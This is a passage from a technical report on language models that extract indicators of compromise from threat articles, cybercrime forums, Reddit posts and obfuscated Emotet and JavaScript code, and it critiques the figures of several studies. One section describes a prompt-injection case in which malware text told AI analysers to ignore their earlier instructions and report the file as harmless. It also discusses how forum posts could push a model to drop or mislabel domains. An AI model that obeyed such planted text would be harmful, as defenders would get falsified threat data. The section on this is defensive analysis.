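| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88% | 727 seconds | 331,766 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 69% | 808 seconds | 319,700 |

o3-mini took 13 times as long as GPT-4o and gained less than three percentage points. Two hours for the whole test is still quick compared with the several hours an analyst spends on one incident, so a team that runs its extraction overnight might not care. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o was more precise than o3-mini and finished in 12 minutes. Few other organisations have Microsoft's training data, and fine-tuning was no guarantee of good results, as the score of the smaller model shows.

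Newer models also cost little compared with an analyst's time. In *A SoK for SoCs*, running the test data for all four experiments, including 45 long sandbox logs, cost about $75 with GLM 5.2, $84 with GPT-5.5 and $207 with Claude Opus 4.8.

A precision of 82% to 88% is hard to judge because Chen and colleagues didn't run a pattern matcher on their articles for comparison. On PRISM, accepting every string that IoC Searcher found would already give 79%. The dispute over hacked websites in PRISM also suggests that some of the models' errors may be disagreements about what an indicator is, although Chen and colleagues consider the correct answers for indicators straightforward to identify.

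The larger gap is recall. Chen and colleagues write that it needs to improve, but their results tables give only precision, time and tokens for indicators. With 1,310 true indicators in the test, GPT-4o's precision of 82.4% is compatible with very different results:

| Strings returned | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 412 | 82.4% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 824 | 82.4% | 63% |
| 1,500 | 1,236 | 82.4% | 94% |

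The recall in the first row is close to that of much newer models on sandbox logs, and the recall in the second is close to the 64% GPT-4o achieved when Froudakis and colleagues simply asked it for all the indicators in a report. An analyst could use the list in the third row to scope an incident, but with the list in the first they would not search for most of the traces. Without a recall figure, we also can't tell whether the fine-tuned GPT-4o is the best of the four. It may have become more precise by returning only the obvious indicators, much as it became more cautious in deep search.

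### A commit ID reported as a file hash

Chen and colleagues document one error in which the model reported a string beginning `96ad4e` as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. The string was a commit ID, which identifies one saved version of a program's code.

Developers use Git to track changes to code. When they save a version, called a commit, Git writes a short record with the author, the date, a message and a pointer to the files. It uses the SHA-1 hash of this record as the commit's ID. Every SHA-1 hash is 40 hexadecimal characters long, so a commit ID looks just like the hash of a piece of malware and can be mistaken for one. Git can also use SHA-256, and those 64-character IDs can be mistaken for malware hashes in the same way. Articles about attacks may well contain commit IDs, for example in a link to the patch for a vulnerability or to published exploit code.

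An automatic pipeline might put the string through four checks:

| Check | Result for the commit ID |
|---|---|
| Does it consist of 40 hexadecimal characters? | Yes |
| Does it appear in the article? | Yes |
| Does the text around it describe a malicious file? | No |
| Does VirusTotal have a file with this hash? | No match |

Chen and colleagues call the error a hallucination. In this report it counts as a misjudged indicator, because the model copied a real string from the article but gave it the wrong label.

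The third check requires reading the text around the string, but a simple rule can remove the string if it stands next to the word "commit" or follows `/commit/` in a web address. The fourth check is inconclusive. VirusTotal accepts SHA-1 hashes and would find no file for a commit ID, but ThreatDown's *Searching for Indicators of Compromise with VirusTotal* explains that no match means only that the sample isn't on the platform, which is also true of a new piece of malware. Looking in the code repository that the article mentions would be more conclusive, because finding a commit with that ID would confirm what the string is.

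A wrong hash of this kind is unlikely to block anything. Git adds a header before it computes a hash, so even a file stored in Git has a Git hash that differs from its ordinary SHA-1. A search for `96ad4e…` across a company's machines would return nothing, but analysts may take the empty result as a sign that the machines are clean, or spend time researching malware that doesn't exist.

### Mapping behaviour to techniques

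Drafting also includes labelling the attackers' actions with entries from ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the non-profit MITRE numbers and describes each known technique. The models did much worse at this than at extracting indicators, with precision between 18% and 35% and recall between 14% and 23%. If these scores were calculated across all 1,565 labels together, GPT-4o returned about 1,275 techniques, of which 355 were right.

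An article prints its indicators, but the agent must infer techniques from the events described, and similar ATT&CK entries can differ in a small detail. One of the Threat Research Agent's drafts covers emails that impersonated the delivery company DHL and carried a malicious zip file. The draft lists the technique as phishing with a link, although ATT&CK has a separate entry for phishing with an attachment. A draft on another incident lists the entry for hiding communications in ordinary network protocols, on the grounds that the attackers had installed malware.

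Some mapping errors are easy to catch. One model labelled T1556.004 as "Bypass User Account Control", but in ATT&CK that number belongs to a technique for tampering with how network devices check logins. ATT&CK lists every technique's number and name, so a program can find all such mismatches. The program can't determine whether the article supports the technique, which is harder to check. Hashes can't be checked the same way because there is no complete list of malicious files.

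Later models look better at mapping. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 identified techniques in sandbox logs with an F1 of 71% to 72%, while GPT-4o's scores in CyberThreat-Eval give an F1 of 25%. The tests are too different to credit the whole gain to newer models, since a log records individual actions and an article describes them in prose. The remaining errors came more from misjudging the evidence in the logs than from not knowing the techniques. Every model missed the same ten techniques in logs where analysts had labelled them and reported them in logs where analysts hadn't. All three models also overlooked masquerading, in which malware imitates something legitimate, in all 21 logs that contained it.

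On these logs, the three models found 73% to 89% of the techniques but only 25% to 31% of the indicators, the reverse of the order of difficulty that Chen and colleagues' results suggest. A model can identify a technique from one convincing trace, even if it misses thirty others of the same behaviour, but each of those thirty counts as a separate miss in a list of indicators. The precision scores on articles suggest that extraction is easier than mapping, but this may not hold for recall.

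### The Threat Research Agent

The agent puts a language model through most of the steps an analyst would take:

1. The model reads the first article and writes search queries about the incident.
2. The agent runs them on Bing, Google and Microsoft's own databases.
3. A model discards links that aren't relevant, then assesses the content of the remaining pages and narrows the selection further.
4. A model combines the material into a draft, with links to the pages it used.
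5. Checking programs compare indicators and techniques with outside sources such as VirusTotal, and correct the draft.
6. Experts review the draft. Their corrections go into the prompts for later drafts.

Each indicator in a draft comes with a link to its source, the publication date and the result of the VirusTotal check. The link lets an analyst check quickly that the indicator was copied correctly. The date is less useful, because it doesn't show when the attackers were using the indicator.

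Chen and colleagues ran the extraction test again with the agent:

| Model | Precision alone | Precision in the agent | Seconds alone | Seconds in the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 85.0% | 580 | 2,286 |
| o3-mini | 85.0% | 88.6% | 7,535 | 9,517 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 90.3% | 727 | 1,938 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 69.4% | 74.7% | 809 | 1,966 |

The agent produced gains of 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The text of the study gives the improvement as 26 points, which may be a misplaced decimal point, since GPT-4o gained 2.6. The agent reduced the share of wrong strings by between a seventh and a quarter. It also added 19 to 33 minutes to each model's test, and GPT-4o took about four times as long as it did without the agent.

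The agent seems to work mainly as a filter. Chen and colleagues say that it raised precision on indicators but lost some recall, again without giving a figure. They report both measures for techniques, where precision rose for all four models, most for o3-mini (from 35% to 42%), and recall fell slightly for all of them. Such a filter can remove wrong entries from a draft, but it won't fix an extraction that missed half the indicators.

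The agent made more difference to the written parts of the report. GPT-4o's descriptions of the attackers averaged 1.5 out of 5 for relevance when the model worked alone and 2.9 when it worked in the agent. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although after two rounds of adjustment its judgements agreed with the experts' in more than 95% of cases. The scores for o3-mini and the fine-tuned GPT-4o with the agent look unreliable. They are identical on all six criteria for describing attackers, so one set may be a copy of the other.

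Experts' comments on individual drafts were mostly favourable. One expert had read several articles about a botnet of hijacked MikroTik routers and was impressed that the agent mentioned a detail they had not picked up from them, that many of the devices came with an administrator account that had a blank password. An expert complained that another draft was convoluted and included too much. The experts were colleagues of the people who built the agent, and Chen et al. didn't measure how much of an analyst's time it saves.

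### Indicators that VirusTotal hasn't seen

On 8 January 2025, the software company Ivanti disclosed a vulnerability in its VPN appliances, which employees use to connect to a company network from outside. Attackers had been exploiting it since mid-December. The agent's draft on the incident lists four MD5 hashes. VirusTotal had a record of one, and the draft marks the other three as not in VirusTotal's database.

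All four were genuine. They appear in the detection rules that Mandiant published on the day of the disclosure in *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025). The three hashes missing from VirusTotal belong to programs that tunnel the attackers' traffic, install hidden access to the appliance, and steal passwords, respectively. In the first days after the disclosure, when defenders were only starting to look for the attackers, a pipeline that deleted every hash without a VirusTotal record would have kept only one of the four.

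The lookup returns the same result for these hashes as for the commit ID, but the source shows the difference. Mandiant's rules print each hash in a field named `md5`, under a description of the malware it identifies. When a hash has no record, the sensible course is to keep it, link to the source and state the lookup result, as the agent did. An analyst can then read the passage, and a program can repeat the lookup a week later.

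A record also needs interpretation. The draft describes the first hash only as "Verified via VT", but an analyst would want to know how many vendors flag the file.

Checking an indicator once may not be enough, because sources change. Wolfram and colleagues updated the password stealer's hash on the day they published it. The agent's draft has the new value, but a copy made a few hours earlier might have the old one.

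Their post also has a table of indicators with seven file paths, none of which is in the draft's list. The agent may not have been meant to collect paths, since Chen and colleagues' examples of indicators are hashes, IP addresses and domains. Some of the paths would have been useful, such as `/tmp/s`, a file the attackers created. But two of them, `getComponent.cgi` and `restAuth.cgi`, are legitimate parts of the appliance into which the attackers had inserted their code. A search for those names would also match healthy devices, so if an extractor returned them, its output would need to include a warning that defenders must examine the files' contents.

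## Cybercrime forums and other text written by attackers

Mandiant's investigators published the Ivanti indicators to help defenders find the attackers. People post on cybercrime forums for other reasons, such as selling stolen data or buying access to a company's network. Their posts can reveal an attack before any threat report does, but some contain lies.

### How this text differs from a report

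A report usually explains what its indicators are, but a forum reply may consist of "try this" and a link, with the explanation in the thread's title or in a post from the week before. Members make typing errors, abbreviate, and use ordinary words in special senses, such as "rat" for a remote access trojan. They may also write in several languages, whereas most research on such forums covers only one, mainly English, according to *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (2026).

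Many posts contain nothing to extract. *TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) collected 874,000 posts from X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord, and pattern matching found no indicator in 77.5% of them. When a post does contain an address, the address may be harmless. Forum members recommend VPN services to each other. They also share IP addresses that belong to the police so that other criminals can block them, but a defender would gain nothing by blocking those addresses.

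### Daily conversations from three forums

Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, tested whether a model could do the first reading of cybercrime forums. They took more than 700 daily conversations, each consisting of one day's posts in one thread, from the forums XSS, Exploit.in and RAMP. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo the day's posts with the thread's title or, if the model had already processed the thread, a summary of the earlier posts.

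The model filled in ten variables for each conversation. It wrote a summary, listed the technologies and industries concerned, and answered seven yes-or-no questions. Two people then read the conversations, coded the same variables and marked where they disagreed with the model. They agreed with each other 95% of the time and settled the remaining cases together. Three of the six authors work for Flare, a company that monitors such forums and supplied the conversations.

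Average accuracy was 96%. The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the accuracy of a program that always answers "no".

| Question | True "yes" | Missed | Wrong "yes" | Accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is someone selling something? | 252 | 2 | 25 | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Is it access to an organisation's network? | 104 | 5 | 4 | 98.5% | 83.1% |
| Is a large organisation a target? | 162 | 30 | 6 | 94.9% | 76.9% |
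| Is critical infrastructure a target? | 102 | 33 | 12 | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Can attackers exploit a vulnerability remotely? | 90 | 16 | 4 | 97.2% | 87.2% |
| Are attackers already exploiting one? | 51 | 3 | 16 | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Does it involve geopolitics? | 253 | 6 | 21 | 95.6% | 59.0% |

The model's accuracy on critical infrastructure was 92.7%, yet it missed 33 of 102 relevant conversations, about a third. On active exploitation, labelling every conversation "no" would also give 92.7% accuracy but would find no relevant conversations. When few conversations are relevant, accuracy mostly measures how well a system recognises irrelevant ones.

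The real recall may be even lower. The answer to some questions was rarely "yes" in the first 500 conversations, so Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues added conversations until each question had at least 50 "yes" answers. If they chose these conversations using the model's answers, as their description suggests, those for which the model wrongly answered "no" were less likely to be included.

On the other three variables, the model was right about industries in 98.9% of cases and technologies in 92.2%, and its summaries were accurate in 98.8%. However, the coders sometimes found that the summaries left out important details, so an accurate summary can still omit a domain that an analyst needs.

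### Errors of time and context

Many of the errors involved posts that told stories. The model recorded a sale when a forum member retold the news that a police officer had been caught selling fake certificates, and again when a post described US charges against a man accused of selling access to companies. The model also missed sales because of the prompt's wording. It had to decide whether "an actor is selling something", so it answered "no" when a member wrote that an item had already been sold.

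Splitting threads by day caused other errors. One seller spent many days advertising a database of Telegram chats, and on one of those days posted only a short update. The model found no useful intelligence in that update, which was correct for that day's text even though the thread as a whole was useful. In another thread, titled "Buy GOV access", a member wanted data from Israel and, less urgently, from Iran. The model's answer on critical infrastructure didn't reflect the title.

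Ambiguous questions also caused errors. Without a definition of "large organisation", the model recognised names like Apple and Netflix but overlooked lesser-known companies. Its answers sometimes contradicted each other. For a vulnerability in a document system of Peru's military, it listed "Critical Infrastructure" as the industry and then answered "no" when asked whether critical infrastructure was a target. A program can find such contradictions and send the conversation to an analyst.

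At least one of the model's supposed errors is debatable. When a seller offered a tool for controlling other people's computers remotely, the model did not record a sale of initial access, and the coders couldn't understand why. But the question was about access to an organisation's network, and such a tool doesn't come with access to any particular network.

None of the ten variables is a domain, an address or a hash, so the study is evidence that a model can choose which conversations an analyst should read, but it provides little evidence about extracting indicators from them. The study also used an old model, from June 2023. A current one would probably distinguish a news story from an offer more reliably, but it couldn't use a title or an earlier post that the pipeline hadn't given it.

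### IoC Stalker

*IoC Stalker* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) looked for the indicators themselves in 18 years of posts from an English-Russian hacking forum. IoC Searcher, the pattern matcher that LANCE also uses, found 885,417 candidate indicators in about 1.1 million posts. The remaining problem was to work out which posts contained malicious indicators.

The system uses a classifier rather than a chat model. It first translates posts into English and replaces every candidate indicator with a placeholder. It then converts the post, the thread's title and the thread's first post into sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The classifier combines these with simpler facts, such as the number of candidates in the post and the author's reputation on the forum. Its inputs don't include the domain or hash itself, so it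 can flag one that nobody has reported before.

Mischinger and colleagues counted a post as malicious if at least one VirusTotal vendor flagged something in it. To predict each year's posts, they trained the classifier only on earlier years, as a working system would have to. F1 averaged 76% and ranged from 68% to 80%. The order of the years matters in such tests. An older method they rebuilt scored 50% when they mixed the years at random and 40% when they kept them in order.

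On an average day, the forum had 24 new posts that could be labeled. The classifier would pass about 8 of them to an analyst, which is a manageable number to read. Of those, 6 would be malicious, and the classifier would miss about 2 other malicious posts.

The study's best-known result is that IoC Stalker detects indicators an average of about 490 days before they appear in public sources. The average covers 281 URLs, detected 536 days early on average, and 34 hashes, detected 107 days early. These items make up about a fifth of the distinct URLs and hashes in the posts it correctly flagged. The lead time is measured to the day somebody first submitted the item to VirusTotal, so a security company may have known about it sooner. The labels also date from 2023, so a link posted in 2015 could have been harmless at the time and become malicious years later, in which case there was nothing to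 detect early.

In one case, a forum member shared a download link for a program called Spectre RAT on 6 April 2022, and VirusTotal first received the link on 15 July. A defender watching the forum would have had it 100 days earlier.

VirusTotal had no record of 43% of the candidates, so Mischinger and colleagues had no labels for them and excluded them from the test. This group is likely to include the newest threats, for which early warning matters most, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier does on them.

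### GPT-5.1 on Reddit

*Exploring LLM-Based Solutions for IoC Extraction and Classification in Social Media* (Giordano, 2026) compared a more recent model, GPT-5.1, with IoC Searcher on 600 Reddit posts. The posts came from several kinds of group, including some where people promote investments and some where they report frauds. Besides domains and URLs, the labels covered cryptocurrency wallets, account names, and the names of people and organisations behind scams.

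| Extraction | Filtering | Malicious found | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | None | 645 | 514 | 56% | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 596 | 495 | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 504 | 128 | 80% | 60% | 69% |
| Patterns | GPT-5.1 | 438 | 65 | 87% | 53% | 66% |

The last row uses essentially LANCE's design, which did much worse here than on threat reports. The model removed 449 of the 514 false positives, but it also rejected 207 of the 645 malicious indicators, or 32%. On PRISM, LANCE wrongly rejected fewer than 2% of the malicious candidates. The filter therefore caused much of the loss in recall, which Giordano attributes to disguised indicators that patterns can't find. One likely reason for the wrong rejections is that a scammer's own post presents the scam as a good investment, so the context the model relies on makes malicious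 indicators look legitimate.

GPT-5.1 was better than pattern matching at reading disguised addresses. It restored an IP address with spaces between the numbers, an email address broken up by slashes, and a domain with "(dot)" instead of a dot. It also recognised Telegram account names in running text, while IoC Searcher needed a full link.

The same flexibility produced hallucinated indicators. One post named a fraudulent site and mentioned the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The model returned the fraudulent site and `coinbase.com`, a domain that did not appear in the post.

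A strict search of the post for every string in the output would catch `coinbase.com`, but it would also remove disguised addresses that the model had correctly restored. It is better for the model to return the original passage along with each restored indicator. A program can then confirm that the passage appears in the post, and a person can check the restoration.

### Checking a post against other evidence

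Nakano and colleagues built TIBlender to investigate the claims in posts before publishing anything. The system uses patterns to extract indicators from each post and from text in attached images, and a language model to summarise the post in English. It groups posts that share indicators or have similar summaries, and a model splits the groups into separate campaigns and rates their severity. Agents then look up domain registrations, past DNS records and vulnerability databases. Two models from different companies assess the evidence without access to each other's assessments, and the system writes a report only if both approve.

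When posts are grouped, those without indicators can help explain those that have them. In April 2026, people on Reddit complained about tampered copies of two popular hardware-monitoring programs, a Discord post linked to a news article, and users on X described a redirected download. Together, the posts showed that the official site's download links led to a server the attackers controlled. When Nakano and colleagues left out all posts without indicators, they lost 77% of the reports.

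TIBlender produced 8,288 reports in 31 days, at about $37 a day. Two security engineers checked 1,000 of them and found that 20 didn't describe a threat anyone could act on and 38 contained at least one unsupported indicator. In 12 of the 20, the system had mistaken a reference website, such as that of a news outlet or security company, for part of the attack, an error that pattern matching on reports also makes.

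The engineers also checked 1,000 of the groups that TIBlender had rated as low severity and discarded, and found 6 real threats (0.6%). TIBlender discarded 172,683 such groups in total, so it probably discarded about 1,000 real threats. Because the sample contained so few threats, the true number could be between about 200 and 1,900.

TIBlender was first to find only 18.7% of the 1,126 indicators that public feeds also listed, a smaller advantage in speed than the system's purpose suggests. Most of its other indicators were in none of the feeds, so they may have been new discoveries or errors. The engineers found about as many errors in reports without any match in the feeds as in the others, which favours the view that the indicators were new.

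This audit is good evidence that the reports follow from their sources but weaker evidence that the sources were honest, because it counted an indicator as supported if a source post backed it up. Only 24% of the reports combined posts from two or more platforms. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically test organised deception.

### False intelligence

Mischinger and colleagues assume that forum members don't know about the monitoring. They add that a seller who wrote confusing posts to mislead a classifier would also put off customers. This is reasonable for sellers, but it doesn't apply to someone who posts only to deceive defenders. That person could describe an attack clearly and claim that a competitor's or a bank's server belongs to the attackers.

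Convincing false threat intelligence is easy to generate. In 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on real threat intelligence, then gave it opening sentences and had it invent the rest. Ten security professionals made 280 judgements of real texts and 280 of invented ones. They judged the invented texts true 220 times (79%) and the real ones 206 times (74%).

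Experienced readers couldn't tell invented texts from real ones by plausibility, and current models write far better than GPT-2. Ranade and colleagues also fed invented texts into a system that turns threat intelligence into a searchable database, and the system then gave wrong answers to queries. An extractor would also produce false intelligence from such texts, even if it copied every indicator accurately.

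Repeated mentions of a domain are weak evidence that it is malicious. Three accounts that name the same domain may have seen three attacks, but two of them may have copied the first, or one person may run all three. Even a flag on VirusTotal may not be independent evidence, since a vendor can take a domain from the same post.

### Text addressed to the model

Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model is supposed to analyse, hoping that the model will obey them. This is called prompt injection. In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware containing text that instructed any AI system examining the code to ignore its earlier instructions and report that the file was harmless. Somebody had uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and it looked like an unfinished experiment.

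Check Point tried the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed its instructions. This was one crude attempt against two models, so a better attempt might still succeed. A forum post or web page could carry similar instructions, for example to leave one domain out of the list or label it benign. If a model followed them, the analyst would see a normal-looking answer with one indicator missing.

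No known instruction prevents this completely, so a pipeline should limit what a deceived model can do. The prompt can mark the source text as material to analyse, and the model that reads it should not be able to change a blocklist or run commands. LANCE's fixed list of candidates also helps, because a deceived model could mislabel a domain but couldn't remove it from the list, and a missing label would be noticeable. A program can search the source for passages that address an AI system and send them to an analyst. Such passages are worth reporting, because there is little reason for them to appear in an ordinary program or forum post.

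### What to establish about a source

Before using an indicator from a forum or chat, an analyst needs to know who first published it and what that person could gain from it. The same domain deserves different checks depending on the answer:

| Who posted it | How it could be wrong | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone selling malware | The offer is exaggerated or is itself a scam | Obtain the file lawfully and run it in isolation |
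| A victim of fraud | They name the real company instead of the site imitating it | Compare the spelling, owner and registration date |
| A criminal accusing a rival | They want defenders to block the rival, or an innocent company | Look for traffic or files from another source |
| A security researcher | They copied an old list or made a typing error | Find the original report and its dates |
| An unknown account | They may have invented the whole story | Use it only as a lead until other evidence appears |

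The author's standing on the forum is a poor substitute for these checks. In IoC Stalker, facts about the author, including reputation and rank, accounted for only 7% of what the classifier relied on. That result concerns whether a post contains something that vendors flag, and the study didn't examine whether respected members lie less often.

The analyst must also find out whether the author saw the attack or is repeating someone else's account, when the attack happened, and what part the indicator played in it. The analyst should read the whole thread, including its title, and read it in the original language if possible, because a translation may turn a slang term into an ordinary word.

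After that, the claim needs support from something its author doesn't control, such as a malware sample from an infected machine or the company's own logs. A recent domain registration alone is not enough, because many new domains are harmless and someone making a false claim can register one to support it.

A team can search old logs for an unconfirmed domain but should wait for independent evidence before blocking the domain. In either case, the team should store the link to the original post with the indicator. If the account later turns out to be fake, the team can find and withdraw every indicator it took from that account.

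## Emotet scripts and encrypted code: from readable strings to hidden ones

Malware needs real addresses to work, unlike a forum post, whose author can invent them. A malicious script that arrives by email often does nothing more than download a larger program and start it. To do this, it needs the program's URL and a file path to save it under. The program then needs the domain or IP address of the server that sends it commands. Anyone who can read the code can extract these indicators, sometimes before the malware has infected anybody.

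Attackers often obfuscate their code, which means rewriting it so that its strings and purpose are hard to read. A scanner that searches files for known malicious addresses then finds nothing.

An analyst can run the script in a sandbox and watch which addresses it contacts. But this takes a lot of resources for large numbers of files, and some malware detects the sandbox or waits until the test is over (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*). A sandbox also shows only what the script did during that run. Emotet's scripts contained about seven download URLs and stopped at the first one that worked (Patsakis and Chrysanthou, 2020, *Analysing the fall 2020 Emotet campaign*), so a sandbox might record one URL and miss the rest. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can in principle find them all.

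### Reading back a hidden URL

An invented script might split a URL across two strings:

`address = "https://updates." + "example.net/load.php"`

The plus sign joins the strings, so the URL is `https://updates.example.net/load.php`. A pattern matcher that doesn't join them finds only `example.net`, which is an altered indicator.

Another script might contain the string `aHR0cHM6Ly9leGFtcGxlLm5ldC9h`. This is Base64, a standard way to write any data with 64 common characters. Each character stands for a number from 0 to 63, or six binary digits, so four characters hold 24 digits, enough for three ordinary letters at eight digits each. The first four characters, `aHR0`, stand for 26, 7, 17 and 52, or `011010 000111 010001 110100` in binary. Regrouped in eights, these digits are `01101000 01110100 01110100`, the codes for the letters "htt". The whole string decodes to `https://example.net/a`.

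### Encoding and encryption

Base64 is an encoding with public rules, so anyone who recognises it can reverse it. Encryption also uses a key, and without the right key, knowing the rules isn't enough to decrypt the text.

XOR is the simplest kind of encryption in the tests below. It compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The letter "e" has the code 101, and suppose the key is 42:

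| | Number | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Letter "e" | 101 | `01100101` |
| Key | 42 | `00101010` |
| Encrypted | 79 | `01001111` |

Applying XOR to 79 with the same key gives 101 again. AES-256, a much stronger standard cipher, puts each block of 16 bytes through 14 rounds of substitution and mixing.

Malware that decrypts its own addresses must have the key or be able to compute it. The key is therefore often in the same file, and an analyst who finds it can decrypt the addresses without breaking the cipher.

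### 2,000 scripts from one campaign

In 2024, Constantinos Patsakis, Fran Casino and Nikolaos Lykousas published a test of language models on real malicious scripts. They took 2,000 Word documents that Emotet's operators had distributed by email. Each document launched an obfuscated script in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. The scripts contained an average of 6.6 download URLs each, and the whole set contained 2,869 different URLs on 2,512 domains.

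One of these scripts joins more than a hundred short fragments into a single string, replaces a marker in it with slashes, and splits the result at every @ sign to get eight URLs. Recovering the URLs requires no key, only many small steps done without a mistake.

The three researchers tested two commercial models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and two that an analyst can run locally without sending malware to another company. In the prompt, they described the steps and told the model to return the URLs without explanation. They counted how many of the known URLs each model recovered exactly, then did the same for the domains alone.

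| Model | URLs correct | Domains correct | Wrong domains returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 88.8% | 1,013 |
| Gemini Pro | 36.8% | 54.1% | 4,024 |
| Code Llama 34B | 22.1% | 35.6% | 5,656 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.6% | 30.3% | 9,415 |

The domain scores are higher because a domain is only part of a URL. If a model fails to replace one marker near the end, the URL is wrong but the domain may still be right. When GPT-4 got the domain right, it got the full URL right about 78% of the time (69.6 ÷ 88.8).

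The full URL matters here because Emotet's operators mostly stored their malware on legitimate websites they had hacked. Patsakis and Chrysanthou found that 45% of the download URLs in their own data were on WordPress sites, and that the malware was usually a couple of folders down.

Many of the wrong domains were altered indicators. Both GPT-4 and Gemini returned `blueyellows[.]com` where the script had `blueyellowshop[.]com`. Others seem to be invented. Code Llama returned placeholder names such as `www.example1.com`, and Gemini returned the domains of YouTube and Facebook, which an automatic blocklist would then block.

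GPT-4's precision at extracting domains depends on how the researchers counted them. If the figures refer to unique domains, GPT-4 found about 2,230 correct ones and 1,013 wrong ones, a precision of 69%. If they refer to every appearance in every script, precision is about 92%. A team would want to know which count the researchers used before relying on the output.

The sample also has little variety for its size. Patsakis and Chrysanthou found only 18 versions of the Word documents in the autumn 2020 campaign, with minor differences, and thought that one publicly available tool had probably obfuscated all the scripts. The scripts all go through a list of URLs, download a file, check its size, run it and stop. At 6.6 URLs per script, the 2,000 scripts contain about 13,200 URLs, but only 2,869 different ones, so each appears in four or five scripts on average.

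A model that can read one of these scripts can probably read many of the others, and the prompt was written for their particular structure. The 69.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle malware that hides its URLs in another way. The researchers also obfuscated some of the scripts again with a second tool, and all four models recovered the strings. But that tool left the strings almost readable, and the models needed several prompts per script.

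For scripts this uniform, a fixed decoding program is cheaper to run than a model and makes no copying errors, as long as the attackers don't change the scripts. When Emotet's operators changed theirs, the existing decoder missed some domains until somebody repaired it. The researchers suggest running a model alongside the decoder to catch domains it misses, which seems sensible if an analyst checks what the model adds.

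### 336 programs with a hidden IP address

Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) built their own test files for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, so they could change the method of hiding and keep the rest of the program the same. They inserted an IP address into each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs, such as sorting and searching algorithms. They then made 12 versions of each program with the address or the code around it disguised, which gave 4,368 files including the undisguised ones.

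In the encrypted versions, the file also contains the key and the code that decrypts the address, so a model has everything needed to recover it. The researchers' software confirmed this by running the code and checking that it returned the right address.

The models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet, Grok-2 and Cohere's small Command-R7B. Each had to say whether the code contained an IP address, answering "yes", "no" or "don't know", and give the address if the answer was "yes". The table shows how often they reported an address.

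| Level | Change to the program | First four models | Command-R7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | Address in Base64 | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | Meaningless variable and function names | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | Useless code added | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | Automatic restructuring of the whole program | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | Address encrypted with XOR | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| 6 | Address encrypted with AES-256 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
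| 7–12 | Encryption combined with level 2, 3 or 4 | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The drop between levels 4 and 5 is clear, but some other numbers are doubtful. Grok reported an address in 35% of all files, or about 1,525, but a perfect score on levels 0 to 4 would require 1,680. According to another passage, Grok succeeded on every encrypted file, but its total is too low for that. Command-R7B's total is also too low for its scores in the table.

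The perfect scores on light obfuscation probably overstate the models' ability. GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to the GPT-4 version that recovered 69.6% of Emotet's URLs, but a short IP address in a sorting program is much easier to find than eight URLs in a hundred fragments. Every file also contained an address, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on this measure, and the test doesn't measure how often the models report an address in a file that has none.

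The models rarely answered "don't know" on the 2,688 encrypted files. In the whole test, GPT-4 Turbo gave that answer only 37 times and Claude 94 times, while Gemini and Grok never did. On the encrypted files, the models nearly always answered "no", which might lead an analyst to stop looking. It would be safer to have a program flag any file that contains a decryption routine, whatever the model answers.

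### Invented addresses

The rate of invented indicators across all queries was 4.8% for Gemini, 0.23% for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.11% for Claude and zero for the other two models. These rates look low partly because they include files in which a model reported nothing. About 12% of the addresses that Gemini reported were wrong.

One address, `192.168.17.101`, accounts for 206 of the roughly 225 wrong answers from all the models. Morales and colleagues' own totals don't support their suggestion that a model falls back on a plausible address when it can't decrypt the real one. Gemini reported an address about 1,680 times, including once for each of the 1,680 files in levels 0 to 4. That leaves almost no reports for the encrypted files, so the wrong addresses must have come from files in which the address was readable or lightly disguised.

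The same error occurred 206 times, which looks like a systematic misreading, perhaps of one Base64 string. If so, the model altered an address rather than inventing one. The error is at least easy to catch, because addresses that begin with 192.168 are reserved for internal networks and can't belong to a server on the internet.

Two of the other wrong answers were the domains of Wikipedia and the University of Auckland's computer science department. The researchers attribute these to the models' training data, but programmers often cite such pages in comments on textbook algorithms, so the models may have copied a real string from the code that wasn't an IP address.

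### Carrying out a cipher and running it

Morales and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and can't reason through a decryption. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because the prompt allowed only the final answer in a fixed format, so the models couldn't write down the steps.

The models did equally badly on XOR and AES, which suggests that they did little actual decryption. If they had worked through the decryption with occasional mistakes, they should have done far better on XOR. The address `203.0.113.45` has 12 characters, so it needs 12 XOR operations. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time would recover the whole address 89% of the time (0.99¹²). AES-256 needs 224 substitutions for a single block (14 rounds × 16 bytes), and a model with the same accuracy would get them all right 11% of the time (0.99²²⁴), even without counting the mixing steps.

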